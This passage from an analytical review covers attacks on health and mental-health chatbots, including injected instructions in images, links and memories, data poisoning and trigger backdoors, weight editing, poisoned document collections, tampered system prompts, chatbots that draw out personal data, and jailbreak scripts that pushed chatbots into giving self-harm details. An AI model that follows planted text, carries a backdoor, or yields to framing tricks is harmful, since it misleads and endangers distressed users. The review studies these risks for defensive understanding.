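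A chatbot built to consult only its operator's own leaflets is less exposed to text planted by strangers, unless someone tampers with the collection. Connecting a chatbot to medical records gives attackers another place to plant text. Goh and colleagues point out that an attacker could put instructions in clinical notes that a hospital imports from elsewhere. Such a note might come from a service the patient trusts, and neither the patient nor the hospital's staff would have any reason to check it for hidden commands.

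Pictures can contain instructions too. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this on a small model that could read images. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) reports 594 attacks on four models, using medical images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. The instruction to report the organ as healthy appeared in the image itself, in an earlier image or in the accompanying text. GPT-4o missed the cancer 22% of the time without an attack and 89% with one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 17% to 57%. Some of the inserted words were too small or faint for a person to notice easily. Someone who uploads a screenshot or a photographed letter to a chatbot could deliver an instruction in the same way, although these four models are now old.

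### Links and pasted text

An attacker can use a link to put text in a user's own message. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* describes a feature that let anyone write a question into a link to ChatGPT. When a user clicked the link, the site filled in the question and submitted it without asking for confirmation.

Developers train models to be less likely to follow instructions in a retrieved web page, but text from a link arrives where the user's own requests normally appear, so the model cannot distinguish it from something the user typed. A link also lets the attacker choose the victim. A former partner can send one to a particular person, and someone in a support forum can post one for everyone there.

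An attacker can also plant text in something the user pastes. Fortune (2025) reported that soon after OpenAI launched its Atlas browser, security researchers steered it with a few words hidden in a Google Doc or with a clipboard link, which puts the attacker's text on the user's clipboard. A user might also paste in a long set of instructions advertised as a way to make a general-purpose assistant a better listener, without noticing a hostile line in the middle. The attack would then appear in the user's own message, so a log of the user's messages may not show whether the user or someone else attacked the chatbot.

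### False memories

Most injected text disappears from the model's input when the conversation ends, but a chatbot's memory feature can preserve it. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed how to plant false memories in ChatGPT through connected apps, uploaded files or images, and web browsing. Rehberger's account, Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, notes that OpenAI had switched memory on by default.

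Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how Rehberger then used a planted memory as spyware in ChatGPT's app for Apple computers. Text from an untrusted source caused ChatGPT to store an instruction as a memory. From then on, the app sent everything the user typed and everything ChatGPT answered to the attacker's server. This continued in new conversations because the software loaded the memory each time. Someone who had confided in ChatGPT for weeks would have had no sign that another person was reading the conversations.

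OpenAI released a fix that blocked only part of the attack. Futurism quoted an explanation that "the vulnerability that was mitigated is the exfiltration vector", meaning the path by which the data left the app. An attacker could still plant the false memory.

In 2025, Tenable found another way to plant memories in ChatGPT. *OpenAI ChatGPT "Command Memories" Injection via SearchGPT* describes malicious text placed where anyone can write, such as the comment sections of blogs and news sites. ChatGPT used a second model, SearchGPT, to read web pages. SearchGPT had no access to the user's memories, presumably to contain attacks from the web. But its findings still had to enter ChatGPT's input to be useful, and the researchers got instructions stored in memory despite this separation. The flaw was unpatched when Tenable wrote its advisory.

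The memory attack was one of seven ChatGPT flaws that Tenable disclosed together. TechRadar's *Researchers claim ChatGPT has a whole host of worrying security flaws* reports that OpenAI fixed some of them in GPT-5 and that others remained. The public record also shows a repair to one earlier data leak, but no general fix for planted memories.

Both researchers focused on stolen data, but a false memory could also affect the support a chatbot gives. The man's app has stored a note that he is close to his brother. If someone replaced it with a note that the brothers no longer speak, the chatbot might stop suggesting that he call his brother on a bad night. The false note contains no command or offensive text, so a filter would be unlikely to remove it. The man might discover it if the app lets him see its stored notes and he thinks to look.

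Goh and colleagues add that when a chatbot serves many people, an attack on one person's conversation could expose what someone else had said. They cite an experiment in which instructions on a web page extracted users' earlier conversations. To prevent this, they advise operators to keep each authenticated user's session memory separate.

### Altered messages and medical advice

Malicious code in the browser can change a message after the user presses send. Many people install browser extensions, small programs that add features to web pages, and some extensions can read and alter everything on a page. Clusmann and colleagues observe that a simple malicious extension could alter a prompt on its way to the model. The user would still see the original words on the screen.

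*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond to messages altered in this way. It used 12 scenarios in which a simulated patient asks for treatment and planted text promotes an unsuitable one. These treatments ranged from red ginseng for diabetes to thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. In some scenarios the planted text tailored the recommendation to the patient's circumstances, and in the most dangerous ones it cited invented guidelines or research.

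Each conversation had six turns. The patient described a complaint, answered questions and then asked for treatment, and Lee and colleagues added the planted text to that third message. They judged the recommendation made in the fourth turn. In the fifth, the patient asked whether the treatment was safe, and the sixth contained follow-up advice. The researchers ran every scenario three times on each of three small commercial models, with and without the planted text, for 216 conversations in all.

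| Model | Unsafe advice at turn 4, with injection | Unsafe advice at turn 6, with injection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All three | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

Without planted text, the models gave unsafe advice in 4 of 108 conversations, so the injection caused most of the failures. The results at turn 6 are arguably more worrying. By then the patient had asked about safety, as a careful person might, but in more than two thirds of the injected conversations the question did not lead to a lasting correction.

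In one scenario, a patient with depression was taking an antidepressant, and the planted text promoted a painkiller that is dangerous to combine with it. All nine injected conversations produced the unsafe recommendation. At turn 6, it persisted in five of them and in none of the nine controls. Lee and colleagues give the p-value for the turn 6 comparison as 0.06 in one place and 0.03 in another. An exact test on five pairs that all differ in the same direction gives 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.06, so the persistence result for this scenario is suggestive at best, and much weaker than the initial result of nine out of nine.

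The paper's counts by level of harm do not match its own list of scenarios. The clinicians on the team rated five scenarios as extremely harmful and four as highly harmful. With nine injected conversations per scenario, the totals should be 45 and 36, but Lee and colleagues report 33 successes out of 36 for extreme harm and 42 out of 45 for high harm. The two rows look swapped, because Claude 3 Haiku refused all three times in the thalidomide scenario, which leaves 42 of 45 in the extreme group, and its other three refusals came in the opioid scenarios for coughs, which leaves 33 of 36 in the high group. If the rows are swapped, the success rate for extremely harmful advice was 93.3%, not the 91.7% in the abstract, though the overall total does not change. The paper's breakdown of the controls by type of scenario also accounts for only one of the four unsafe replies.

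In October 2025, Lee and colleagues repeated the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models, this time simulating malicious browser code that added hidden instructions to the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in five of five conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. None of the models recommended it without the injection. In the one failed attack, the planted content began to influence Claude's replies before the model corrected itself. Five successes in five tries are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 48%, so the test shows that these models were vulnerable but doesn't measure the rate precisely.

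The biggest limitation is that both experiments assume the attacker already controls the channel between the patient and the model, so the study is better evidence of what models do with planted text than of how easily someone could plant it. Lee and colleagues argue that prompt injection requires no privileged access, which is true of a planted web page, but their own test starts with code inside the patient's browser. An attacker with that much control could often rewrite the reply on the screen without using the model. The planted text also arrived as part of the patient's own message, which models have good reason to trust, so the same text in a retrieved page might have succeeded less often.

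The six models are also no longer the leading ones. Their successors do much better on tests of injected commands, but a command to transfer money is easier to recognise as planted than a plausible sentence about treatment. A related medical comparison, *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, found substantial vulnerability in all seven models it tested. It prompted them to write health disinformation, so it measured whether they complied with a harmful request and did not repeat the experiment by Lee and colleagues.

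### False content that contains no command

Planted text can be a false detail rather than an instruction. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient descriptions, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test or disease that does not exist. After physicians checked the descriptions, the researchers gave them to six models and counted a failure whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail as though it were real.

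Without a special warning, the models failed in 50% to 82% of cases. A prompt designed to reduce such errors lowered the average failure rate from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six models, from 53% to 23%. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. Setting it to zero made no significant difference, which suggests that the false continuation was often the most probable one.

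A larger study from Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, tested how the wording of a falsehood affects whether models accept it. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*, the researchers sent 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts containing false health claims. They took the claims from social media, from real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation inserted, and from 300 invented patient descriptions. They presented each claim once in neutral wording and ten times with a named logical fallacy, such as a slippery slope.

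Models were especially likely to accept falsehoods written in authoritative clinical prose. Most of the fallacies made them less likely to accept a claim, perhaps because poor arguments resemble the unreliable text that models have learned to reject. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, told HealthExec that what matters to the models "is less whether a claim is correct than how it is written". Klang and Mahmud Omar worked on both studies, so the studies are not fully independent.

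A high failure rate does not always mean a high risk to patients. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) make this point about dentistry in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, where an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol would lead a clinician to do very different things. The same applies to chatbots used for support. If a model accepts a laboratory test that doesn't exist, the user may only be confused, but a false rule about stopping an antidepressant could do serious harm.

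These experiments also differ from injection because they do not depend on the model confusing instructions with data. If developers found a reliable way to separate the two, a hidden command in a web page would no longer work, but the model would still use a false sentence in a leaflet as data. A falsehood of this kind does not have to come from an attacker, since a patient can introduce one by misremembering a diagnosis.

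## How can a chatbot be corrupted before the user opens it?

A false claim about antidepressants can enter a conversation through a leaflet that the chatbot retrieves. The claim could also have been in the model's training data, or somebody could have added it by editing the model's weights or the system prompt. In these cases the attacker doesn't have to contact the user, and the user has no suspicious link or page to avoid.

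### Misinformation in training data

Developers take much of their pretraining text from the open web, where anyone can publish. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text, by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to produce harmful medical errors, yet they scored as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks.

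The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* puts the increase in harmful answers from poisoning at 4.8%, measured with prompts designed to provoke them. The poisoning therefore made errors somewhat more common but did not make the models reliably wrong. A single user would be unlikely to notice an increase that small, but it would affect every product built on such a model.

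A share of 0.001% is one token in 100,000. For a model trained on a trillion tokens, the attacker would need

10¹² × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁷

or 10 million tokens of misinformation, which is roughly the length of 75 long books. A language model can generate that much text cheaply. Getting it into a training set is harder, because developers choose and filter what they collect. NYU Langone, the New York hospital system behind the study, describes one possible way in. The team showed how an attacker could use invisible code to hide fake articles in web pages, where the programs that gather training text might pick them up. One of the team's examples was a fabricated study on the safety of brain surgery without anaesthesia.

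In principle, this attack requires only the ability to publish text. But Alber and colleagues altered the dataset themselves in their laboratory experiment, so they measured the effect of misinformation already in the training data, not how much of a stranger's text would get there.

### Backdoors from 250 documents

Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training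 set.

The backdoor did not work reliably in any model with only 100 documents, but it worked in models of every size with 250. The largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for a standard 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the largest model.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in randomly chosen tokens. A model trained on these documents wrote normally until the trigger appeared, and then produced gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured the change with perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

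exp(−(1/n) · Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Perplexity is low when each token is easy to predict from the ones before it and high when the text is close to random. The researchers counted an increase in perplexity of more than 50 as a success, and by the end of training the increases exceeded 200.

A user who received gibberish would see at once that the chatbot was broken. Harmful therapy advice has to read well, suit the person's situation and appear only when the attacker wants it to. Souly and colleagues did not try to plant anything like that during pretraining, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant a backdoor that bypasses a model's safeguards than one that produces gibberish.

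The team also planted two other backdoors. One made a partly trained model switch from English to German. The other came closer to a safety failure. The researchers used fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller set of examples, to teach an open-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The trigger works like a jailbreak that only the attacker knows. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

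The pretraining backdoors might not survive in a finished chatbot. Souly and colleagues tested them before the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they say they have not demonstrated an attack that persists through a realistic version of that training. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. An earlier team found that gibberish backdoors survived later training in models with up to 7 billion weights, but Souly and colleagues call the evidence so far inconclusive.

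The trigger also has to reach the model. If it is a rare string, the attacker must get the user to paste it in or get the chatbot to retrieve a page that contains it. Users would type an ordinary phrase such as "I can't sleep" on their own, but the training data would contain many harmless uses of it, which would teach the model to respond to it normally.

This kind of competition may also explain why Alber and colleagues needed so much more text. Their attack had no trigger, so the false articles competed with all the accurate text on the same subject in the training data. Ten million tokens would be about 6,000 documents of the average length used in the backdoor study. That study therefore doesn't show that 250 web pages could change what a chatbot tells everyone about antidepressants.

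Souly and colleagues cite an older experiment in which about 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples gave a model a negative attitude to words and phrases the attacker chose. If the phrase were the name of a medicine or a type of therapy, many users would type it on their own. The experiment used T5, a much older kind of model, so it is weak evidence about current chatbots.

Anthropic argues that an attacker's main obstacle is getting a chosen page into the training data, rather than the number of documents required. Someone who could guarantee that a developer would include one web page could make that page longer. An analysis cited by Souly and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, enough to poison about 0.27% of Dolma, another common training set. That is 270 times the share that Alber and colleagues used, but nobody carried out the attack.

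### False facts written into the weights

An attacker who has a copy of a model can change its weights directly instead of tampering with its training data. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) did this in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* by altering one layer, which held 1.1% of the model's weights.

Some layers of a language model work rather like a lookup table. Let k be the list of numbers that represents a subject, such as aspirin, and let W be the layer's table of weights. The layer's output, Wk, carries information that the model associates with aspirin. If an attacker wants the output to be v instead, the simplest change is

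W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For another subject j whose numbers are unrelated to those for aspirin, kᵀj is zero, so W′j = Wj and the output stays the same. In a real model the representations overlap a little, so practical methods use a more complex formula to limit side effects. But the simple version shows how someone can replace one fact and leave the rest of the model's knowledge almost unchanged.

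Han and colleagues tested their attack on 1,025 biomedical statements. The attack made the false version of a statement much more probable and the true version less probable, even when the researchers reworded the prompt. The false facts also affected related answers. After one edit, a model described a drug for high blood pressure as a treatment for high blood sugar in several contexts.

In another test, Han and colleagues wrote 1,048 false statements related to questions from the American medical licensing exam and used them to alter a small Llama 3 model. The altered model's answers differed from the original's on 36% of the questions. This figure counts any changed answer, so it does not show how often the model gave the wrong answer an attacker wanted. They also used the method to make a Llama 3 model less likely to refuse requests, and the jailbreak success rate on a public set of tests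 rose from 2% to 58%.

For this attack, the attacker must be able to change the model's weights. An outsider can't edit the model behind ChatGPT without breaking into OpenAI, but anyone can edit an open-weight model and upload the altered copy for others to adapt. Han and colleagues made the edits in the laboratory, but the upload is hypothetical.

### Poisoned fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the usual way to specialise a general model, and it gives an attacker an opportunity to corrupt the model. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, used real hospital notes to create clean and poisoned training examples for three tasks. The poisoned examples discouraged vaccination, or recommended dangerous drug combinations or unnecessary scans. They then fine-tuned each model on either clean or poisoned examples and tested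 it on patient notes.

| Model | Recommended vaccination: clean → poisoned | Recommended a dangerous drug combination: clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 77.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% |
| PMC-Llama 13B (a medical model) | 88.6% → 2.5% | 1.5% → 74.1% |

These changes are far larger than those Alber and colleagues produced, but the attacker also needs far more control. Harmful recommendations became more frequent as the share of poisoned examples rose, and for two types of scan the effect levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were poisoned. This seems to conflict with the finding that a fixed number of examples is enough, but the difference probably comes from the trigger. Souly and colleagues used a trigger to mark when the model should misbehave, whereas clean and poisoned examples in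 the medical study gave opposite answers to the same kind of question.

A contractor who slips a few bad answers into a large dataset might therefore plant a backdoor but would have trouble changing the model's usual advice. Changing that advice would take someone who controls most of the dataset or runs the fine-tuning, such as a supplier or the operator. Yang and colleagues had that control in a laboratory, and their results don't show that anyone has attacked a medical product this way.

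In the same study, malicious instructions in the prompt and poisoned fine-tuning had almost the same effect on GPT-4o, with dangerous drug combinations in 61.2% of cases under the instructions and 60.2% after fine-tuning. PMC-Llama largely resisted the instructions, apparently because it was bad at following any instructions, but poisoned fine-tuning still worked on it. An attacker who already writes the system prompt has little reason to retrain a capable model. Fine-tuning is more useful to someone who wants to pass the model on, because the harmful behaviour is stored in the weights and the next operator will find nothing odd in the prompt.

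### Why a tampered model can pass ordinary tests

A benchmark checks a small sample of what a model can do. Suppose that an attacker's edit affects one medical question in 10,000 and that a benchmark contains 1,000 questions chosen at random. The chance that the benchmark misses the edit completely is

(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

Even if one affected question appears, a wrong answer lowers the score by only a tenth of a percentage point. A backdoor is even harder to find, because the model answers normally unless the tester happens to include the trigger.

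Han and colleagues found that their edits did not change perplexity on ordinary text. Yang and colleagues tested clean and poisoned versions of GPT-4o on three medical benchmarks and judged that they performed at the same level. However, the version that recommended dangerous drug combinations scored 61.2% on one benchmark, against 67.7% for its clean counterpart. That gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. On another benchmark, the poisoned version scored 80.2% and the clean one 80.8%. The version that ordered unnecessary scans scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart on all three benchmarks. A hospital that receives a tampered model has no clean counterpart for comparison, so a score of 61.2% would look ordinary.

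Medical benchmarks are also mostly exam questions with one correct answer. Goh and colleagues recommend making the model reason through complicated cases, because a planted falsehood is more likely to disturb a long chain of reasoning than a single answer. Such tests could well expose an edited fact, but they would miss a backdoor if its trigger never appeared.

Further safety training may not remove a backdoor. Goh and colleagues cite research by Anthropic in which backdoors survived the main methods developers use to make models safe. A company could therefore build a support app on a tampered model, add its own safety training and still release the app with the backdoor in place. Anthropic's researchers planted those backdoors after pretraining, so the result applies more directly to a malicious supplier than to a stranger who publishes web pages.

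Tampering can leave traces in a model's weights. Yang and colleagues found that poisoned fine-tuning changed the weights of one Llama model more than clean fine-tuning did. Shrinking the largest values reduced unnecessary X-ray recommendations from 100% to 72%, but helped less with some other harmful behaviours. A tester would also need to know what normal weight changes look like, which is one reason to check where a model came from before adopting it.

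### Poisoned document collections

A chatbot with an honest model can still give bad advice if someone has tampered with the documents it consults. Retrieval software typically converts the user's question and every document into lists of numbers, q and d, and measures how closely they match:

similarity = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The software adds the few highest-scoring documents to the model's input. A planted document therefore has to score well for the attacker's target question, and its text has to lead the model to the attacker's answer.

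In *PoisonedRAG*, Wei Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) wrote texts with two parts, one to get the text retrieved and one to make the model give the attacker's chosen answer. When they planted five of these texts for each target question in a collection of millions, the models gave that answer about 90% of the time. Five were enough because the model receives only the top-ranked documents, so the millions ranked below them don't affect the answer.

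The target questions were short and factual, and the attacker knew them in advance. Messages to a support chatbot are longer and less predictable. A man who cannot sleep after his divorce might mention his insomnia, his brother and his tablets in the same message, so an attacker would find it harder to write a document that ranks first. But an attacker could still write documents on common subjects, such as how to stop taking an antidepressant.

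A stranger may be able to add a page to a collection gathered from the web, whereas altering approved leaflets usually takes an insider or a supplier. *PoisonedRAG* is a laboratory demonstration that assumes the attacker has already added the texts. An operator who discovers a bad leaflet can delete it immediately, which is much easier than removing false information from a model's weights. Until the leaflet is deleted, users may trust answers based on it more because they appear to come from a proper source. Han and colleagues note that even clinicians may lack the time to check such an answer against the original guideline.

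### Hostile instructions in the system prompt

The operator of a chatbot can make it harmful without any of these techniques, by writing harmful instructions in the system prompt. *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion* (Modi, Menz and colleagues, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2025) tested how well five commercial models resist this. The researchers instructed the models to give incorrect answers to health questions in a formal and scientific tone, then asked each model ten questions twice.

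Of the 100 answers, 88 contained health disinformation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta each gave it in all 20 answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 8 of 20. The false claims included myths about depression and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and the claim that garlic can replace antibiotics. According to the University of South Australia (2025), where Modi works, the researchers had also told the models to invent references from reputable sources.

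The 88% is an average over four models that never resisted and one that often did, so it doesn't predict what any particular model will do. All five models are now old. The questions also covered well-known myths, such as the claim that sunscreen causes skin cancer, which many users could look up. A depressed man would find it harder to check a chatbot's claim that his brother was tired of hearing from him.

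Modi and colleagues also built a disinformation chatbot in OpenAI's GPT Store, which lets people without programming skills publish customised versions of ChatGPT. The Daily Star's *Can AI chatbots easily be misused to spread credible health misinformation?* reports that they later deleted it, and that they found two chatbots already open to the public that behaved similarly. RT Magazine's *AI chatbot safeguards fail to stop health disinformation* reports that the public chatbots gave disinformation in 97% of their answers.

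These two examples are evidence that such chatbots exist, and that making one takes little more than an account and a paragraph of instructions. They come from a store with more than three million chatbots, so they do not show how common such chatbots are. The makers of these two may have believed what their chatbots said, in which case nobody intended to deceive the users.

### Characters that other users create

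On platforms such as Character.AI, users create characters by describing how they should talk, and other people can then chat with those characters. The description is part of the system prompt, so a stranger with a free account partly acts as the operator, although the platform still supplies the model and the filters.

Futurism reported in November 2024 that Character.AI was hosting characters that encouraged disordered eating, including one presented as a weight-loss coach. Futurism also found dozens of suicide-themed characters there. *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* (404 Media, 2025) described characters made with Instagram's tools that claimed to be qualified therapists and invented licence numbers when a reporter asked for their credentials.

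These were real products open to the public, so the evidence is stronger in that respect than any of the laboratory results on poisoning. But reporters looked for bad examples, so their reports are weaker evidence of how common the harmful behaviour is. They also usually couldn't tell whether a character's creator had asked for the behaviour or the model had improvised it. For example, a creator might write only that a character is a kind and experienced therapist, and the model could invent the licence number to stay in character.

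A well-meaning creator can still make an unsafe character. The BBC reported in January 2024 that a Character.AI character called Psychologist had received 78 million messages. A psychology student in New Zealand had made it for his own use and never expected it to become popular. He was not a threat actor, but people were seeking help from a character with a professional title that no chatbot can hold.

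### Chatbots that draw out personal information

A hostile operator may want users' personal information more than influence over their beliefs. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised experiment at King's College London on getting users to disclose such information. The researchers combined three open-weight models with four system prompts to make 12 chatbots, and assigned each of 502 volunteers to one. The volunteers learned the full purpose of the study only afterwards.

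One prompt was harmless. A second told the chatbot to ask openly for personal information, and a third told it to help with the user's request first and then ask. With the fourth, the chatbot also helped before asking, but it showed empathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality as well. The models refused when the researchers plainly told them to collect personal details, so the researchers essentially jailbroke them from the operator's position, by giving them a role in which building a profile of the user seemed a normal part of the job.

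King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) reports that all three malicious designs collected significantly more information than the harmless one, up to 12.5 times more. On an optional form given before the chat, 24% of people disclosed personal data, while more than 90% of those who talked to a malicious chatbot did so in conversation.

The empathetic design collected significantly less information than the two blunter designs, although the university's announcement calls it the most effective. But its users considered it less of a privacy risk, trusted it about as much as the harmless chatbot, and were no more likely to say they had given false details. The researchers confirmed 40 cases of false information by comparing conversations with the volunteers' recruitment records. Of these, 33 came from users of the two blunter designs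 and four from users of the empathetic one. An operator who wanted accurate information and no complaints might well choose the empathetic design.

A good support chatbot would also reflect someone's feelings and promise not to judge them, so people who want emotional support can't infer the operator's motives from a chatbot's warm manner. Questions about health and relationships would seem natural in that setting too.

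The volunteers were paid for a short task, could talk about whatever they liked, and mostly revealed details such as their age, hobbies and country. People who use an app for weeks because they are in distress may reveal much more, although they might also be more careful with an unfamiliar app than with a university study. The experiment shows that real people give personal details to such a chatbot, but the researchers ran it on their own servers and did not look for malicious chatbots already in use. Zhan and colleagues note that anyone could publish a malicious one on the GPT Store, Poe or Character.AI using only a system prompt.

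### Changes to a live system prompt

The system prompt can also change after users have come to trust a chatbot. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began replying to users of the social network X with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa. Newsday reported xAI's explanation that an employee had changed Grok's instructions to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The company called the change unauthorised. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes an xAI statement that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented".

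It was the second such incident that year. In February, somebody had instructed Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, and xAI had blamed its staff then too, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial* (2025). After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten its reviews and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

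Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI updated Grok's published instructions a few days before its antisemitic posts in July 2025, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI blamed a faulty update that restored old instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours. xAI attributed the May incident to an insider attack and the July incident to a mistake, but the two looked much alike from the outside. Both explanations rely on xAI's description of its own systems.

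These incidents happened in a product with a very large audience, and the one in May required only an employee who could get around a review. Neither involved mental health support, but a changed system prompt immediately affects everyone who uses the chatbot, without any retraining. If about 1.5 million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week, and each has one such conversation at a random time, roughly 140,000 of those conversations would fall within any 16-hour period.

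People noticed Grok's behaviour quickly because it was posting in public, often in answer to unrelated questions. Conversations with a support chatbot are private. If an employee quietly removed the instruction to give the number of a crisis line, each user would see a reply without the number and would have no reason to think that the chatbot would have included it the day before.

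## Do safeguards against suicide and self-harm content survive hostile testing?

Most published jailbreak tests concern weapons or hacking. In *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'*, Schoene and Canca (2025) tested whether chatbots would give dangerous information about suicide or self-harm to a user who had said they wanted it for themselves. Schoene and Canca knew of no earlier study of jailbreaks in mental health.

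### Two hand-written scripts

Schoene and Canca wrote one script of nine messages about self-harm and another of eleven about suicide. Each opened with a direct request that made the user's intention plain. Later messages recast the subject as academic or hypothetical and asked for more and more detail, but the imagined user never took back the original statement. The researchers refined the wording by hand over many trials and reported these results for six chatbots:

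| Chatbot | Self-harm script | Suicide script |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o, paid | Safeguards failed | Safeguards failed |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o, free | Safeguards held | Safeguards held |
| Perplexity | Safeguards failed | Safeguards failed |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Safeguards failed | Safeguards held |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Safeguards failed | Safeguards held |
| Pi | Safeguards held | Safeguards held |

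Safeguards failed in four of the six chatbots on self-harm and two of the six on suicide. Paid ChatGPT and Perplexity gave the most dangerous answers, which they tailored to a particular person. A practising doctor confirmed that the information could contribute to a death. At one point paid ChatGPT refused, but it continued once the user repeated that the question was academic.

Schoene and Canca write that five of six models answered the original question in at least one script, but their table shows four. One of those four is Claude, which they say gave only general academic information about self-harm, without explicit methods. If Claude's answers don't count as a failure, the self-harm result is three of six. They acknowledge that they set no threshold for deciding when a model had failed.

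They also report a single outcome for each chatbot and script, although a model's replies vary by chance. The paid and free versions of ChatGPT had opposite results under the same model name, which could be due to chance or to different filters or settings. The free account also switched to another model when it reached its usage limit.

In the successful runs, the chatbots usually responded well to the user's opening statement of intent, and the rest of each conversation suggested that they had not lost track of it. Schoene and Canca think it more likely that the models gave the academic framing more weight than the stated intent. They argue that such a statement should trigger protections that are much harder to undo, but concede that users could then avoid those protections by never stating their intent.

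### The same scripts a few months later

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, reran both scripts on newer models and on Ash, a purpose-built chatbot by Slingshot AI. Four of the study's six authors work for Slingshot, and a fifth has received research funding from the company. The team ran each script 100 times per model, which gave 900 replies to the self-harm script and 1,100 to the suicide script.

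| Model | Unsafe replies, self-harm (of 900) | Unsafe replies, suicide (of 1,100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 12 |

The study says that DeepSeek V3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 also did almost perfectly, but gives no counts for them.

Scoring whole conversations, as Schoene and Canca did, would have made these results look worse. In 100 conversations using the suicide script, GPT-5.2 gave 12 unsafe replies. That is 1.1% of its replies, but between 2% and 12% of the conversations contained at least one. The study also reports that Ash did not differ significantly from any other model, with p = 1 in every comparison. That can't be right for Ash's one unsafe reply against GPT-5.2's 12, where the same test gives a p-value of about 0.003. This value is itself only a guide, because replies within a conversation are not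 independent.

How replies were counted cannot explain the improvement in GPT-4o. In the original test, paid ChatGPT began to comply at the third message of the suicide script, and a model that did so consistently would have given hundreds of unsafe replies when retested. OpenAI may have changed the model between the tests. Stamatis and colleagues also tested it through the API instead of the app, and used GPT-4o itself to judge whether each reply contained enough information to answer the original request. Schoene and Canca sometimes adjusted their wording to suit the conversation, which an automatic rerun does not do. Some later messages in the scripts make sense only if the chatbot has already given an answer, so a model that refuses early faces a much weaker attack.

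A simpler attack in the same study was more effective. The researchers took 30 requests about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and drug use from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. They sent each request 100 times on its own and 100 times with a short, innocent-sounding reason for asking.

| Model | Harmful replies, all topics: plain → with a reason | Harmful replies, suicide and self-harm: plain → with a reason |
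|---|---|---|
| Ash | 6.2% → 12.3% | 0.4% → 10.0% |
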